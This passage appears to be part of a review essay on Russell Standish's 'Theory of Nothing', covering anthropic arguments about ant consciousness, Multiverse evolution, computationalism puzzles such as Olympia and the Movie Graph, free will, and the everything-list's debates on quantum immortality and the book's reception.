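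Standish developed the argument in a separate paper, *Ants are not Conscious* (2008), where the density falls as m^−1.5. The same calculation gives about 1 in 3,700. He rejects, with 99% confidence, the claim that all animals down to the size of ants are conscious, but he can't rule out that all mammals are. On his curve, a 99% test excludes only size cut-offs for consciousness below about 7 grams, roughly the weight of a harvest mouse.

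In *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets*, Simpson (2015) used similar reasoning to estimate the size of intelligent aliens. Larger animals tend to have smaller populations, so most intelligent individuals should belong to species with smaller bodies than average. If we are typical individuals, then most intelligent species are larger than ours. Simpson estimated their median body mass at 314 kilograms. By starting with species that are already intelligent, Simpson avoided the hardest part of Standish's calculation, which is deciding which animals are conscious.

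### Who belongs in the draw?

The ant argument depends on a reference class, the group from which we treat ourselves as a random draw. Standish uses all conscious beings. If the class instead contains only beings that can ask why they are not ants, it excludes ants whether or not they are conscious, so we cannot infer anything about ant consciousness from the fact that we are human.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that this kind of inference has no special connection with observers and applies to any set of things from which we might have a selected sample. We can apply it to invertebrates, for example. Nearly all animals are invertebrates, and we are vertebrates. We conclude that being human isn't the result of a random draw from all animals, not that invertebrates don't exist. Standish's figures support the same conclusion, but they don't identify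 consciousness as the property that separates us from ants. Intelligence or language would fit them equally well.

Jason made a similar objection with a thought experiment. An alien creates 5,000 women and 5 men, and after they have all died creates 5 women and 5,000 men. A man in the experiment should be 99.9% confident that he is in the second group. If he then learns that he is in the first, Jason said, he should accept that somebody had to be there. Standish answered that one can't define the reference class so arbitrarily. That is reasonable, but choosing "all conscious beings" as the reference class needs a defence too.

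Even if ants belong in the class, they may not count equally. The physicist Don Page, who discusses the comparison with ants in *Mindless Sensationalism*, weights conscious experiences instead of counting individuals, so human experience could dominate even if humans were a minority. Toby Pereira similarly suggests in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that a random point in all conscious experience would probably fall in a human mind, because humans arguably have more conscious experience than other animals.

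The effect can be large. An ant has about 250,000 neurons and a person about 86 billion. If each neuron counts equally, the world's ants outweigh its people by only about seven to one, although there are 2.5 million times as many ants. The chance of being human in a draw from ants and people then rises to about 1 in 8, which is too high to show that ants lack consciousness. Nobody knows whether neurons are the right unit, but the argument depends on choosing one.

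Later results from the mirror test also suggest that body mass is a poor guide. In this test, researchers mark an animal in a place it can see only in a mirror and watch whether it tries to remove the mark. Helmut Prior and colleagues reported in 2008 that some magpies did. In a 2022 study by Masanori Kohda and colleagues, all 14 newly tested cleaner wrasse, fish that weigh a few grams, scraped their throats after seeing a brown mark there. Marie-Claire and Roger Cammaerts reported in 2015 that ants tried to clean a blue dot off their heads in front of a mirror, but that result is much less well established.

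None of this directly contradicts Standish's statistics, which limit how many small animals can be conscious but not which species they belong to. A few small species could be conscious without making humans improbable. The test is also an imperfect measure of self-awareness. Jason said that it favours animals that rely on sight, and that people might do badly on a smell-based version designed by dogs. Standish agreed and had said so in the book. But if a wrasse is self-aware and many larger animals are not, no single body mass separates conscious animals from the rest. Someone convinced that ants are conscious could also take that as a reason to reject the self-sampling assumption.

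### Evolution in the Multiverse

The answer to the Occam catastrophe relies on evolution to produce complicated observers from simple laws. In chapter 6 Standish extends evolution to the Multiverse, the many worlds of quantum mechanics. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out three requirements for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents.

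In the Multiverse, variation comes from quantum events, since each possible outcome happens in some world. Selection occurs when an observer experiences one of the outcomes, and the anthropic principle excludes those that leave no observer. Heredity comes from the Schrödinger equation, which makes each state depend on the one before. An extremely unlikely step towards intelligent life would still happen in some worlds, and only those worlds would contain anyone to notice it.

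However, worlds don't reproduce. A successful animal can have ten offspring and make its genes more common, but if a world with a weight of 0.25 splits into ten, the weights of the new worlds still add up to 0.25. Lifeless worlds also keep their full weight, though no one is there to observe them. So selection in the Multiverse only filters which worlds are observed, and eyes and brains still have to develop gradually through ordinary biological evolution inside each world.

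Standish calls evolution the only creative process. By creation he means an increase in information, which a deterministic program can hardly produce. If a program of length |p| runs for t steps, anyone can specify the result by giving the program and the number of steps, so the shortest description of the result has at most about

|p| + log₂(t)

symbols. A program of 1,000 symbols that runs for 10^30 steps can't get much beyond 1,100. Random symbols do add information, but most of it is useless. Evolution combines a source of novelty with a way of keeping what works. The Multiverse as a whole creates nothing, because it contains every outcome, and only the observers inside it see new information appear.

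If evolution is the only creative process, creative brains must work in a similar way, and Standish infers that they exploit randomness. Small random fluctuations at the connections between neurons are a plausible source, since chaotic brain activity can amplify them.

Standish tested the role of randomness in Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs. Like most software, Tierra normally gets its randomness from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a short starting number into a long, random-looking sequence. This sequence drives the programs' mutations. If creation needs true randomness, a better source should help, but Standish compared sources and found no real difference.

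This suggests that the limit on deterministic programs, though a theorem, has little to do with creativity in practice. Information in Standish's scheme depends on the observer, so pseudo-random mutations are new to anyone who can't work out the starting number. The formula also leaves out much of what people mean by creativity. A short program can print every theorem that follows from a few axioms, yet a mathematician can still learn much from a new proof.

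Standish wrote in 2006 that no machine had yet been creative. Machines have since found new mathematical results. In an early example, Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues reported in 2022 that their program AlphaTensor had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

### Olympia and Klara

If minds need randomness, a deterministic computer can't fully reproduce one. Standish supports this with an argument from the philosopher Tim Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). Maudlin imagines a machine called Klara that is conscious because it runs the right program. He then imagines recording every state Klara passes through and building a second machine, Olympia, that replays them but seems much too simple to be conscious.

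A defender of computationalism can reply that Olympia isn't running the program, because a different input would have changed what Klara did but not what Olympia does. Maudlin therefore attaches a copy of Klara to every step of the recording. If a state ever differed from the recording, the copy at that step would take over. Olympia would now respond correctly to any such difference, but none occurs, so the copies never do anything. If they make Olympia conscious, disconnecting them makes it unconscious without altering anything that happens in the machine.

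The everything-list message *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind* presents the puzzle as a conflict between three claims: that a person's brain activity at a given time determines what they experience then, that for every experience some program would produce it on any suitable machine, and that a physical system has experiences if a computer could implement it by performing some computation.

A giant look-up table raises a similar difficulty. It stores a reply to every possible conversation, so it behaves like a person without doing any thinking. Even for messages of 100 characters drawn from 30 symbols, it would need about 10^148 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A functionalist can say that the table behaves correctly but has the wrong internal organisation to be conscious. That answer is harder to give for Olympia, whose active parts do what Klara's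 did.

Colin Klein offered a different solution in 2015. Olympia gets its states from a recording it didn't compute, which makes it a special case of an oracle machine, a computer with access to ready-made answers. Klein argued that this isn't the kind of computation on which consciousness might depend, and if so, the spare Klaras make no difference.

Standish replies that in the Multiverse, events that don't happen here happen in other worlds. The copies of Klara are therefore active somewhere, either because the machine receives different inputs or because noise causes an error. But it is hard to see why that should affect what Olympia experiences here. If an error has a chance of one in a trillion, worlds in which the copies stay idle have almost all of the weight. Standish would need to explain why consciousness depends on the remaining trillionth, and whether an even smaller fraction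 would be enough.

### Marchal's version of computationalism

Marchal had independently published a similar argument, the Movie Graph Argument, in 1988. It begins with a conscious artificial brain whose parts sit in a glass plate and signal to one another with light. Someone films the brain at work, cuts some of its connections and projects the film onto it, so that each part still lights up at the right moment. Once the film supplies all the signals, the plate is unnecessary. The projector's lamp then seems unnecessary too, which leaves a moving strip of film. Since motion is relative, a person walking past a stationary strip would have to make it conscious.

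Standish objects that replaying a film doesn't create a new experience at the time and place of the replay. He holds that the experience belongs to the original computation recorded on the film.

Maudlin and Bruno Marchal agree that computationalism conflicts with the view that consciousness depends on physical activity alone. Marchal (2015) wrote on the list that Maudlin leans towards giving up computationalism, while he himself keeps it and leans towards giving up materialism. Marchal's alternative uses a program called the universal dovetailer. It runs programs a step at a time, returning to earlier ones as it adds new ones, so it eventually reaches every step of every program. Infinitely many of these programs pass through your present state of mind and then diverge, so you can't know which continuation you will experience, even though the dovetailer is deterministic.

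Standish assumes functionalism, so he accepts that a machine with the right organisation would have a mind. He calls computationalism strictly false, because a program alone can't produce the randomness he thinks minds need. He still regards it as a useful approximation, and allows that Marchal's version may avoid this objection, since its observers experience chance without any randomness in the underlying program.

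Standish later wrote that computationalism is compatible with physical dependence only if we live in a Multiverse, in which case the underlying hardware has no influence on what anyone observes. He also considers whether a conscious computation needs random input from its surroundings. Such a need would weaken the case against computationalism, because a deterministic program with a random input is easy to build. He thinks dreams don't rule it out, since a dreaming brain still processes its own noise.

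### The ability to act irrationally

In chapter 9 Standish defines free will as the ability to do something irrational. A perfectly rational agent with fixed goals takes the best available action, so anyone who knows its goals and situation can predict it. Standish suggests that evolution selected against this predictability. Social animals gain by predicting one another, so it is useful to be hard to predict, and this in turn favors better predictors. Some randomness is an advantage in this arms race.

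A simple game shows the benefit of being unpredictable. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player chooses heads 70% of the time, the first can always choose heads and win 70% of the games. If the second player chooses at random with equal chances, no strategy lets the first win more than half on average. But choosing at random is then the rational policy, as John von Neumann's 1928 work on game theory showed. Standish's examples therefore support unpredictability better than they support irrationality.

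A more basic objection is that randomness isn't free will. If a random event in my brain makes me turn left, I seem to have no more control than if the laws of physics had determined the turn. Standish replies that free will is emergent, meaning that it belongs to the description of a person and not of the particles. Just as water is wet although a single water molecule isn't, a person can decide to turn left although no atom decides anything. This answers people who think that physics leaves no room for decisions, but it doesn't explain why adding randomness gives a person more control. Someone who thinks the brain is deterministic could also give the same reply.

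Standish similarly argues that the law judges people, not their neurons, so an offender can't escape blame by pointing to a random event in the brain. This describes legal practice well, but the law connects responsibility with the ability to respond to reasons, not with irrationality. Under the M'Naghten rules, which English judges set out in 1843, defendants have an insanity defence if a "defect of reason" from a disease of the mind kept them from knowing what they were doing or that it was wrong.

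In 1884, William James suggested a better role for chance, in which it supplies possible actions and the person then chooses among them. This fits Standish's account of creativity, in which random variation is useful only because something selects from it. On this view, control comes from the selection, and a pseudo-random source of options would work as well as a truly random one, as it did in Tierra.

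## Quantum immortality, the everything-list debate and the book's readers

Chapter 8 applies the book's account of observers to death. It directly shows the influence of the everything-list, whose members had been arguing since at least 1999 over quantum immortality, the claim that nobody ever experiences their own death. Standish defended a version of the claim, and his main opponent was Jacques Mallah, then a graduate student at New York University.

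### Why nobody would experience dying

Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of surviving an illness. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, the patient survives in branches with 1% of the total weight and dies in the rest. Supporters of quantum immortality say the patient should expect to recover, because the other branches contain no patient to experience anything. The same reasoning applies to the next illness and eventually to old age.

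Doctors would still see patients die at the usual rate, so mortality statistics can't test the claim. Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation disagree about it. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, places Tegmark among those who accept it and Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace among those who think many worlds gives no reason to expect survival. O'Brien argues that rejecting it also raises problems. For instance, critics have to explain why someone who has survived a great danger shouldn't count that as evidence for many worlds.

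Quantum immortality is a disputed thought experiment, and Standish warns his readers not to act on it. Even if the claim were true, bereaved families would be as real as the survivors, and the survivors might not be well. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre has called it "foolish (and selfish) in the extreme" to let the idea guide any life-or-death decision.

The claim depends on the "no cul-de-sac" conjecture, which holds that every observer moment has a successor in at least one branch. The strings in the Plenitude are infinite, so someone who has read 101 can always go on to 1010 or 1011. But the conjecture also requires at least one of these continuations to describe the same observer, still conscious, and that depends on the observer map. The TIME postulate doesn't guarantee a successor either, because an ordered sequence can have a last member.

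Marchal's logic of what machines can prove about themselves has the same gap. In the usual models of that logic, every path through the possible states comes to an end. Marchal adds a condition of consistency that supplies the missing continuation, but by Gödel's second theorem a consistent machine can't prove its own consistency.

Even if the conjecture is true, the survival it predicts may be very limited. Tegmark suggested that brain cells would give out gradually, so self-awareness would fade until the end was "sort of like when an amoeba croaks". Each moment in such a decline could have a successor that was slightly less aware. Mallah read the remark as an argument against quantum immortality, but Standish thought it described what quantum immortality might be like. In a February 2009 exchange, Standish (2009, in *KevinTryon: Jacques Mallah*) said that the theory predicts only a "good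 innings" for everyone. Senility, rebirth as a different consciousness, some kind of afterlife or a transfer to a computer might follow. Some of these are hard to tell apart from death, so the conjecture is easiest to defend when it makes the weakest claims about survival.

### From doomsday to old age

Mallah's objection adapts the doomsday argument. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far. If each of us is a random draw from everyone who will ever live, there is a 95% chance that we are not among the first 5%, in which case there will be at most 2 trillion people in all. A civilisation that filled the galaxy would soon pass that number.

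In Appendix B of the book, Standish applies this reasoning and finds that just over a century remains in the worst case, where population grows exponentially until it crashes. When Dai (2007) started a discussion of such reasoning on the list with *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Standish gave the figure as less than 100 years. He added that "disaster" need mean only a falling population, and that a decline to about a billion people over two centuries, followed by a slower one, would probably be enough.

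Standish also reported that the argument would have predicted a disaster on one earlier occasion, during the Golden Age of ancient Greece, and that population did fall substantially around 200 BC. This is weak support because the Golden Age is usually dated to the fifth century BC, and a single match found afterwards is little evidence.

The philosopher Günther Greindl objected in the same discussion that unlikely things happen to somebody. Someone wins the lottery, and an early human may simply be early. That is true, but a win can still be evidence about which lottery the winner entered. If one lottery pays out on one ticket in ten and another on one in ten million, a winner who doesn't know which ticket they bought should suspect the first. The doomsday argument is weak in its assumption of a random draw, which has the same reference-class problem as the argument about ants.

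Mallah applied this reasoning to the moments of a single life. If a person lived for a million years and each year had the same weight, the first century would contain one moment in 10,000, and in an endless life it would contain almost none. Yet we find ourselves at ordinary ages. Mallah concluded that the weight of a person's later moments must fall as the person dies in more and more branches. He did not deny that some branches contain a 1,000-year-old version of each of us, but thought their weight was too small to matter.

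The list member Jesse Mazer found both the doomsday argument and quantum immortality plausible but saw that they conflict. To reconcile them, he imagined that minds in the far future might merge by replaying each other's lives from the beginning. Someone who had existed for an immense time could then repeatedly have the experiences of a 30-year-old and remember nothing earlier. Mazer admitted that this was far-fetched, and it shows how much one has to assume to keep both arguments.

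### Absolute and relative sampling

List members distinguished two opposing ways to reason about observer moments. The absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA) treats your present moment as a random draw from all observer moments, weighted by measure. The relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA) takes your present moment as given and treats only your next moment as a random draw, from the moments that could follow.

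To see the difference, suppose a creature has a 50% chance of surviving each year and we follow it for four years. The four years have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 15. Under the absolute assumption, the chance of finding yourself in the fourth year is 1 in 15. Under the relative assumption, a creature in its third year is certain to experience the fourth, because the branches in which it dies contain no later moment to sample.

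In an October 1999 message to Dai's list, Mallah defined the absolute version exactly. The effective probability of an observation with a feature X is

P(X) = (measure of observations with X) / (total measure).

Mallah then imagined that he and a man called Joe compare their ages. If their lifespans follow the same distribution, Mallah should be no more likely to see that he is very old than to see that Joe is. Standish had replied to an earlier version that the two cases differ because Mallah's own age depends on whether he exists to see it, while Joe's doesn't. That is correct if Joe can die while Mallah watches, but Mallah's example requires both men to be alive and to see both ages, which removes the difference.

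Standish, Marchal, Papaioannou and another list member, Quentin Anciaux, favoured the relative version, while Mallah and Saibal Mitra argued against quantum immortality. The dispute was often sharp, and by July 2000 Mallah was describing "two long-opposed camps" and calling the relative assumption "idiotic". In his reply on Dai's list, Standish suggested that the two assumptions answered different questions, though he still thought the absolute one was wrong for predicting how old people find themselves to be. Mallah's more substantial objection, in a November 1999 message to the same list, was that the relative version would need "new, strange and complicated laws of psycho-physics".

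That complaint is about a real gap in the argument. According to physics, the total weight of the branches containing the patient falls to 1%. The relative assumption makes survival certain by dividing by that 1%, which is reasonable if we already know that the patient will experience something next. But that is the point in dispute, so the relative assumption gives quantum immortality only if we also accept the no cul-de-sac conjecture.

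In his own 2007 message, Dai attacked the absolute assumption with a different argument. He imagined that a scientist has uploaded you into a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 copies of you, making 91 in total. You must then guess whether it landed on 0, and your family gets financial support if you are right. Across the ten equally likely outcomes there are 100 versions of you, and 91 of them are in the world where the die landed on 0. The absolute assumption therefore gives you a 91% chance of being in that world. But answering "not 0" gets your family the support in nine worlds out of ten, so Dai would give that answer and ignore the 91%.

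The programmer Hal Finney replied that the 91% might still be right. If the copies lived separately for a few days, most people would agree that they were probably in the larger group, but they would still choose what was best for their families. Papaioannou pointed out that the answer would change if the reward went to the copies themselves. The example shows that people can have reasons for a choice that don't depend on where they probably are, but it doesn't refute the absolute assumption. Similarly, under the relative assumption, someone convinced that they would experience only survival would still have to care about the branches in which they left other people behind.

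### Would adulthood be a mystery?

Standish's reply in the book seems to turn Mallah's argument against him. If the weight of a person's moments always falls with age, a moment drawn at random is more likely to be an early one. Standish writes that it would then be "mysterious why we should ever observe ourselves as adults" (p. 146), and he treats this as reducing Mallah's argument to absurdity.

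The reply fails if weight falls only because people die. If weight stayed constant over a life of exactly 80 years, the 62 years after the 18th birthday would hold 77.5% of it. If 0.5% of the remaining weight disappeared each year, they would still hold about 74%. The first year would then be the most likely single year, but with only about a 1.5% chance. For childhood and adulthood to be equally likely, weight would have to fall by about 3.5% a year. For adulthood to have only a 1% chance, it would have to fall by about 23% a year. Real death rates in childhood and early adulthood are far lower than that.

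Standish had a reason to expect a steeper decline. In his July 2000 message, he linked the measure of an observer moment to its complexity, meaning how much history it contains. Adults have learned more than children, so each adult moment has less weight, but there are also more possible adult moments. In the book's terms, someone who has read 101 has a weight of 1/8. Reading another symbol leads to one of two moments, each with a weight of 1/16, so their combined weight is still 1/8. Mallah made this point in the 2009 thread, crediting a 2003 message by Mitra, and added that adulthood lasts longer than childhood.

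On 10 February 2009, Standish quoted the passage from page 146 and accepted the correction. Mallah had convinced him that the weight might fall slowly enough over the first 80 years for such arguments to lose their force. He mentioned infant mortality as a possible exception but doubted that it counted, since babies might not be conscious until their brains reorganise in the second year. He granted that his objection "may be overegged", but maintained his main objection, that Mallah relies on the absolute assumption.

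### What counts as surviving

Papaioannou tried to isolate the disagreement with a virtual-reality example. Two computers run the same minute of your experience, from 5:00 to 5:01. Then both stop, and a third computer runs the next minute from the saved data. Mallah observed that the first minute has twice the measure of the second, so if you haven't looked at the clock and know only that it is close to 5:01, you should bet at two-to-one odds that it is before 5:01. Papaioannou replied that you *have* looked, so you know that it is 5:00 and that the next minute will follow. This would be just as certain if the first minute had 10^100 times the measure of the second.

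Both answers are reasonable, because Mallah's concerns someone who doesn't know the time and Papaioannou's concerns someone who does. Mallah's argument about age is of the first type, since it concerns what we should expect before we take our age into account. The relative assumption doesn't address that question, and its supporters need a reason to reject the question, since people reason sensibly about the time when they wake in a dark room. The absolute assumption doesn't specify which moment follows which, so it can show that very old moments are rare without showing that anyone's experience stops.

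Later in the thread, Papaioannou and Mallah almost agreed about the facts. Papaioannou said that "I will wake up tomorrow" means only that someone sufficiently like me will wake up in my bed. "Exactly," Mallah answered, but he added that if far fewer such people wake up tomorrow than woke up today, then for practical purposes I will probably die overnight. For Papaioannou and Anciaux, one successor was enough. They still disagreed about whether survival is a matter of degree, which cannot be settled by calculating measure.

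George Levy suggested that measure might grow as entropy increases and more branches become available, which could offset the loss from deaths. Mallah answered that, if so, unstable atomic nuclei would decay faster than the Born rule predicts, and experiments agree with the Born rule. Mitra objected more lightly that a pleasant dream of his had ended suddenly, although quantum immortality implied that the version of him in the dream should have expected to live forever. Papaioannou replied that if Mitra remembered the dream, that version had continued.

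The dispute was still going in September 2019, when Bruno Marchal (2019) quoted, in a reply, the claim that Mallah's argument "has not been satisfactorily rebutted". That month Brent Meeker, another long-standing member, suggested that the answer depends on the shape of the branching. He described quantum immortality as the theory that the branches are infinitely deep, and asked whether they might also be infinitely wide (Brent, 2019). If people split into enough new versions at ordinary ages, those versions could outweigh even an endless old age. But this works only if each new version adds weight, and under the Born rule the versions share the weight of the moment they came from.

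Philosophers have since considered the reverse problem. *The Quantum Doomsday Argument* examines the idea that, if worlds branch from a shared past, we should be almost certain that we will have no future experience. If each branch counts equally, later moments vastly outnumber the present one, so it would be surprising to find ourselves this early. The paper rejects this argument, though it seems that branching can be used to argue against immortality as easily as for it.

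### What readers made of the book

Searches turned up no review of *Theory of Nothing* in an established newspaper, magazine or journal. Its public reviews come from individual readers, mostly people who already liked the subject. On Goodreads, the book has 57 ratings averaging about 4.1 out of 5, with 23 five-star ratings and no one-star ratings. Only seven of these readers have written reviews.

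The most critical review is by Ivan Vuković, a theoretical physicist, who in 2019 called the book "a proper book written by a knowledgeable man" but cringed at some of its ideas. He found the absolute self-sampling assumption "patently absurd", thought the use of the anthropic principle sloppy, and objected to drawing concrete conclusions from modal logic. On the first point he agrees with Standish against Mallah, and the modal logic is Marchal's. Vuković recognised that Standish doesn't endorse everything he describes, but found this often far from clear, a natural risk in a book that both summarises a group's discussions and argues for its author's position. He liked the derivation of quantum mechanics, though he wanted to think about it more.

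Other readers disagreed about the mathematics. One took off a star because the book uses equations where, in this reader's view, a good science writer would manage with prose, while another was glad that Standish hadn't hidden the equations as many popular books do. Two who read it as an e-book found the formulas hard or impossible to read, and one of them gave up. One of the two had read it as a follow-up to Tegmark's *Our Mathematical Universe*, and the other thought they had found it in that book's bibliography. A third, who summarized each chapter and gave the book five stars, described chapter 8 as very hard.

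The book has also had a small creative following. HPCoders, Standish's website, links to Nilsson's Swedish translation, *Teorin om Ingenting*, and to an anonymous piece of fiction called *A conversation*. The site also has a poem by Austin Torney in which a little hut next to Borges's library is said to hold the same information. The joke is that, by the book's formula, the complete library contains no more information than an empty hut.

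Much of the everything-list's argument about immortality began before the book and would have happened without it, but the 2009 exchange led Standish to correct a page of the book. The list also brought the book new readers long after publication. In January 2015 a member who had just downloaded the free PDF praised its idea that something is the "inside view" of nothing.

Standish's later papers mostly develop the book. The two from 2008 expand its treatment of ants and complexity, and the one from 2016 returns to the Movie Graph Argument. In 2007 he said he wanted to turn appendix B into a peer-reviewed article. In January 2015 he said on the list that measured values can only be rational numbers, and that there are therefore no more distinct observer moments than whole numbers. This remark may matter more for the physics. It fits his observer map, which assigns a whole number to each meaning.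 But it also means that an observer can't pass through a continuous range of distinct moments, so the continuous time in his derivation of the Schrödinger equation could only be an approximation.
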